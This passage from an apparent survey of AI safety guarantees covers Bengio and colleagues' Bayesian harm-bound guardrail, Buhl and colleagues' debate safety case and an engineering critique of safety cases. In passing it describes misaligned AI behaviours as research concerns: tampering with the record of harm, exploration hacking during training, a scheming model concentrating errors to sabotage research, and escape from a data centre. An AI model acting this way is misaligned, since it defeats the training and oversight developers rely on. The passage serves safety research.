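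Another theorem allows the data to depend on earlier events and the conditions to change. It uses the same rule as the imitator for deciding which theories to keep. If w is the prior weight of the true theory and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any kept theory.

With an α of 0.0005, the guardrail keeps the third theory and estimates the risk at 80%. With an α of 0.01, it drops that theory and the estimate falls to 1%. The theorem does not apply if the true theory is missing from the list or has too little prior weight for the chosen α.

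To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible theories of how the arms pay out. The machine exploded and ended the game if a single reward was too high, so the best-paying arms were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 pulls each.

With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With an α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls amounts to a 93% risk over the game.

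For larger values of α, the estimated risk was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this was mostly true of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the estimates were usually too low.

The theorem offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data as long as the recorder works, so a small enough α probably keeps both. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the data would count against the correct theory.

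Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still label harmless actions as harmful, which would make the guardrail too cautious. Calculating the weights and searching for the most cautious plausible theory are very hard, and a complete theory of the world would be too large to handle. Developers also have to turn an ordinary-language definition of harm into something that has a probability. Neural networks could approximate many of these calculations, but the agent might learn to exploit their errors, so developers would need separate evidence that the networks were reliable.

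### Making honesty the winning strategy

Buhl and colleagues try to limit misaligned outputs through the incentives in training. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, a model trained to imitate human judges picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. In the version they have in mind, one debater breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Their safety case has four main claims:

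1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. With such play, the system is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below ε, a slightly higher limit.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome where it is used.

The limit ε′ would come from a proof about the game rather than from counting errors in a labelled sample, which would be a big advantage for work that people can't reliably label. But the proof requires that the judges have no serious systematic biases, that a debater can't win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find, and that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the result of the debate. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for the last requirement blank.

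The first claim has a similar gap. A model could avoid trying a winning strategy, such as an honest argument, so that training never reinforces it. This is called *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it, including looking inside the model, but they don't yet know how to rule it out.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours, sends out a paper, and is then reset. They assume the worst about every error but argue that successful sabotage would take at least Z of them. If the agent takes m actions in a run, Markov's inequality gives

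P(at least Z errors in a run) ≤ mε / Z.

With 10,000 actions, an error rate of 0.1% and a Z of 100, the limit is 10%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take an error rate of 0.001%. If errors were independent, 100 errors in a run would be far less likely than 10%, but a scheming model could make 100 errors in one run in ten and none in the others. A tolerant setting therefore improves the guarantee by a factor of Z, provided that errors cannot add up across runs.

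They also give a version for losses of different sizes. If one action can lose at most ρ, and the developers retrain the model every k actions, then the total loss over T actions is at most about

ρk√T + ρε′T,

ignoring constant factors. With a maximum loss of $100, retraining every 10 actions and an ε′ of 0.1%, the total over a million actions is about $1.1 million, or $1.10 per action. If one action could cause a catastrophe, ρ would be enormous and the formula would be useless. For such settings, Buhl and colleagues hope to debate and train on candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. They also think the remaining errors might tend to be minor ones, but they have not shown this.

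### How the assumptions compare

The table includes learning with a mentor as a separate row because it replaces the prior with a measure of similarity.

| Approach | Assumption about the prior | Must the truth be among the hypotheses? | Under changed conditions | Can developers compute it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bound | Fixed before seeing the sample | No | Needs new labels or a known limit on the change | Yes, for compressed models |
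| Conservative imitation | Gives the true demonstrator enough weight | Yes | Holds, because the imitator can ask | Only in toy problems |
| Learning with a mentor | None | Yes, the mentor's policy must be in the class | Holds if the distance measure is right | No, not for realistic problems |
| Bayesian harm bound | Gives the true theory enough weight | Yes | Holds in the version for changing data | Only in toy problems |
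| Debate safety case | None | No, but honest play must win | Needs continued training and tolerance of errors | No |

A badly chosen prior only loosens a PAC-Bayes bound, but giving the truth too little weight in conservative imitation or the Bayesian harm bound can make the guarantee false. A low α protects against this, but only by making the system ask or refuse more often.

### What safety engineers would still ask for

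Even a valid bound would be only part of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues complain that some published AI safety cases go straight from a claim to test results without arguing why the results support the claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely approves a decision that someone has already made. They also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of development, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

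Engineers begin by identifying hazards. They eliminate those they can, reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest, and record who accepts the remaining risk. The theorems above apply only once someone has defined the harmful event, so the bound does not cover any hazard that the definition leaves out. Buhl and colleagues identify three hazards for their research agent (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) but analyse only the first.

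Feakins and colleagues object to relying on tests of a finished system. This objection applies less to debate, where the central evidence is a theory of training. In their own example of a safety argument, they list debate as possible evidence from the development stage. They also accept qualitative arguments, and expect many of the quantitative methods used in engineering to work poorly for frontier AI.

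British safety regulation includes the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means developers must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Proving that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1% would not be enough if they could make it much lower at a reasonable cost.
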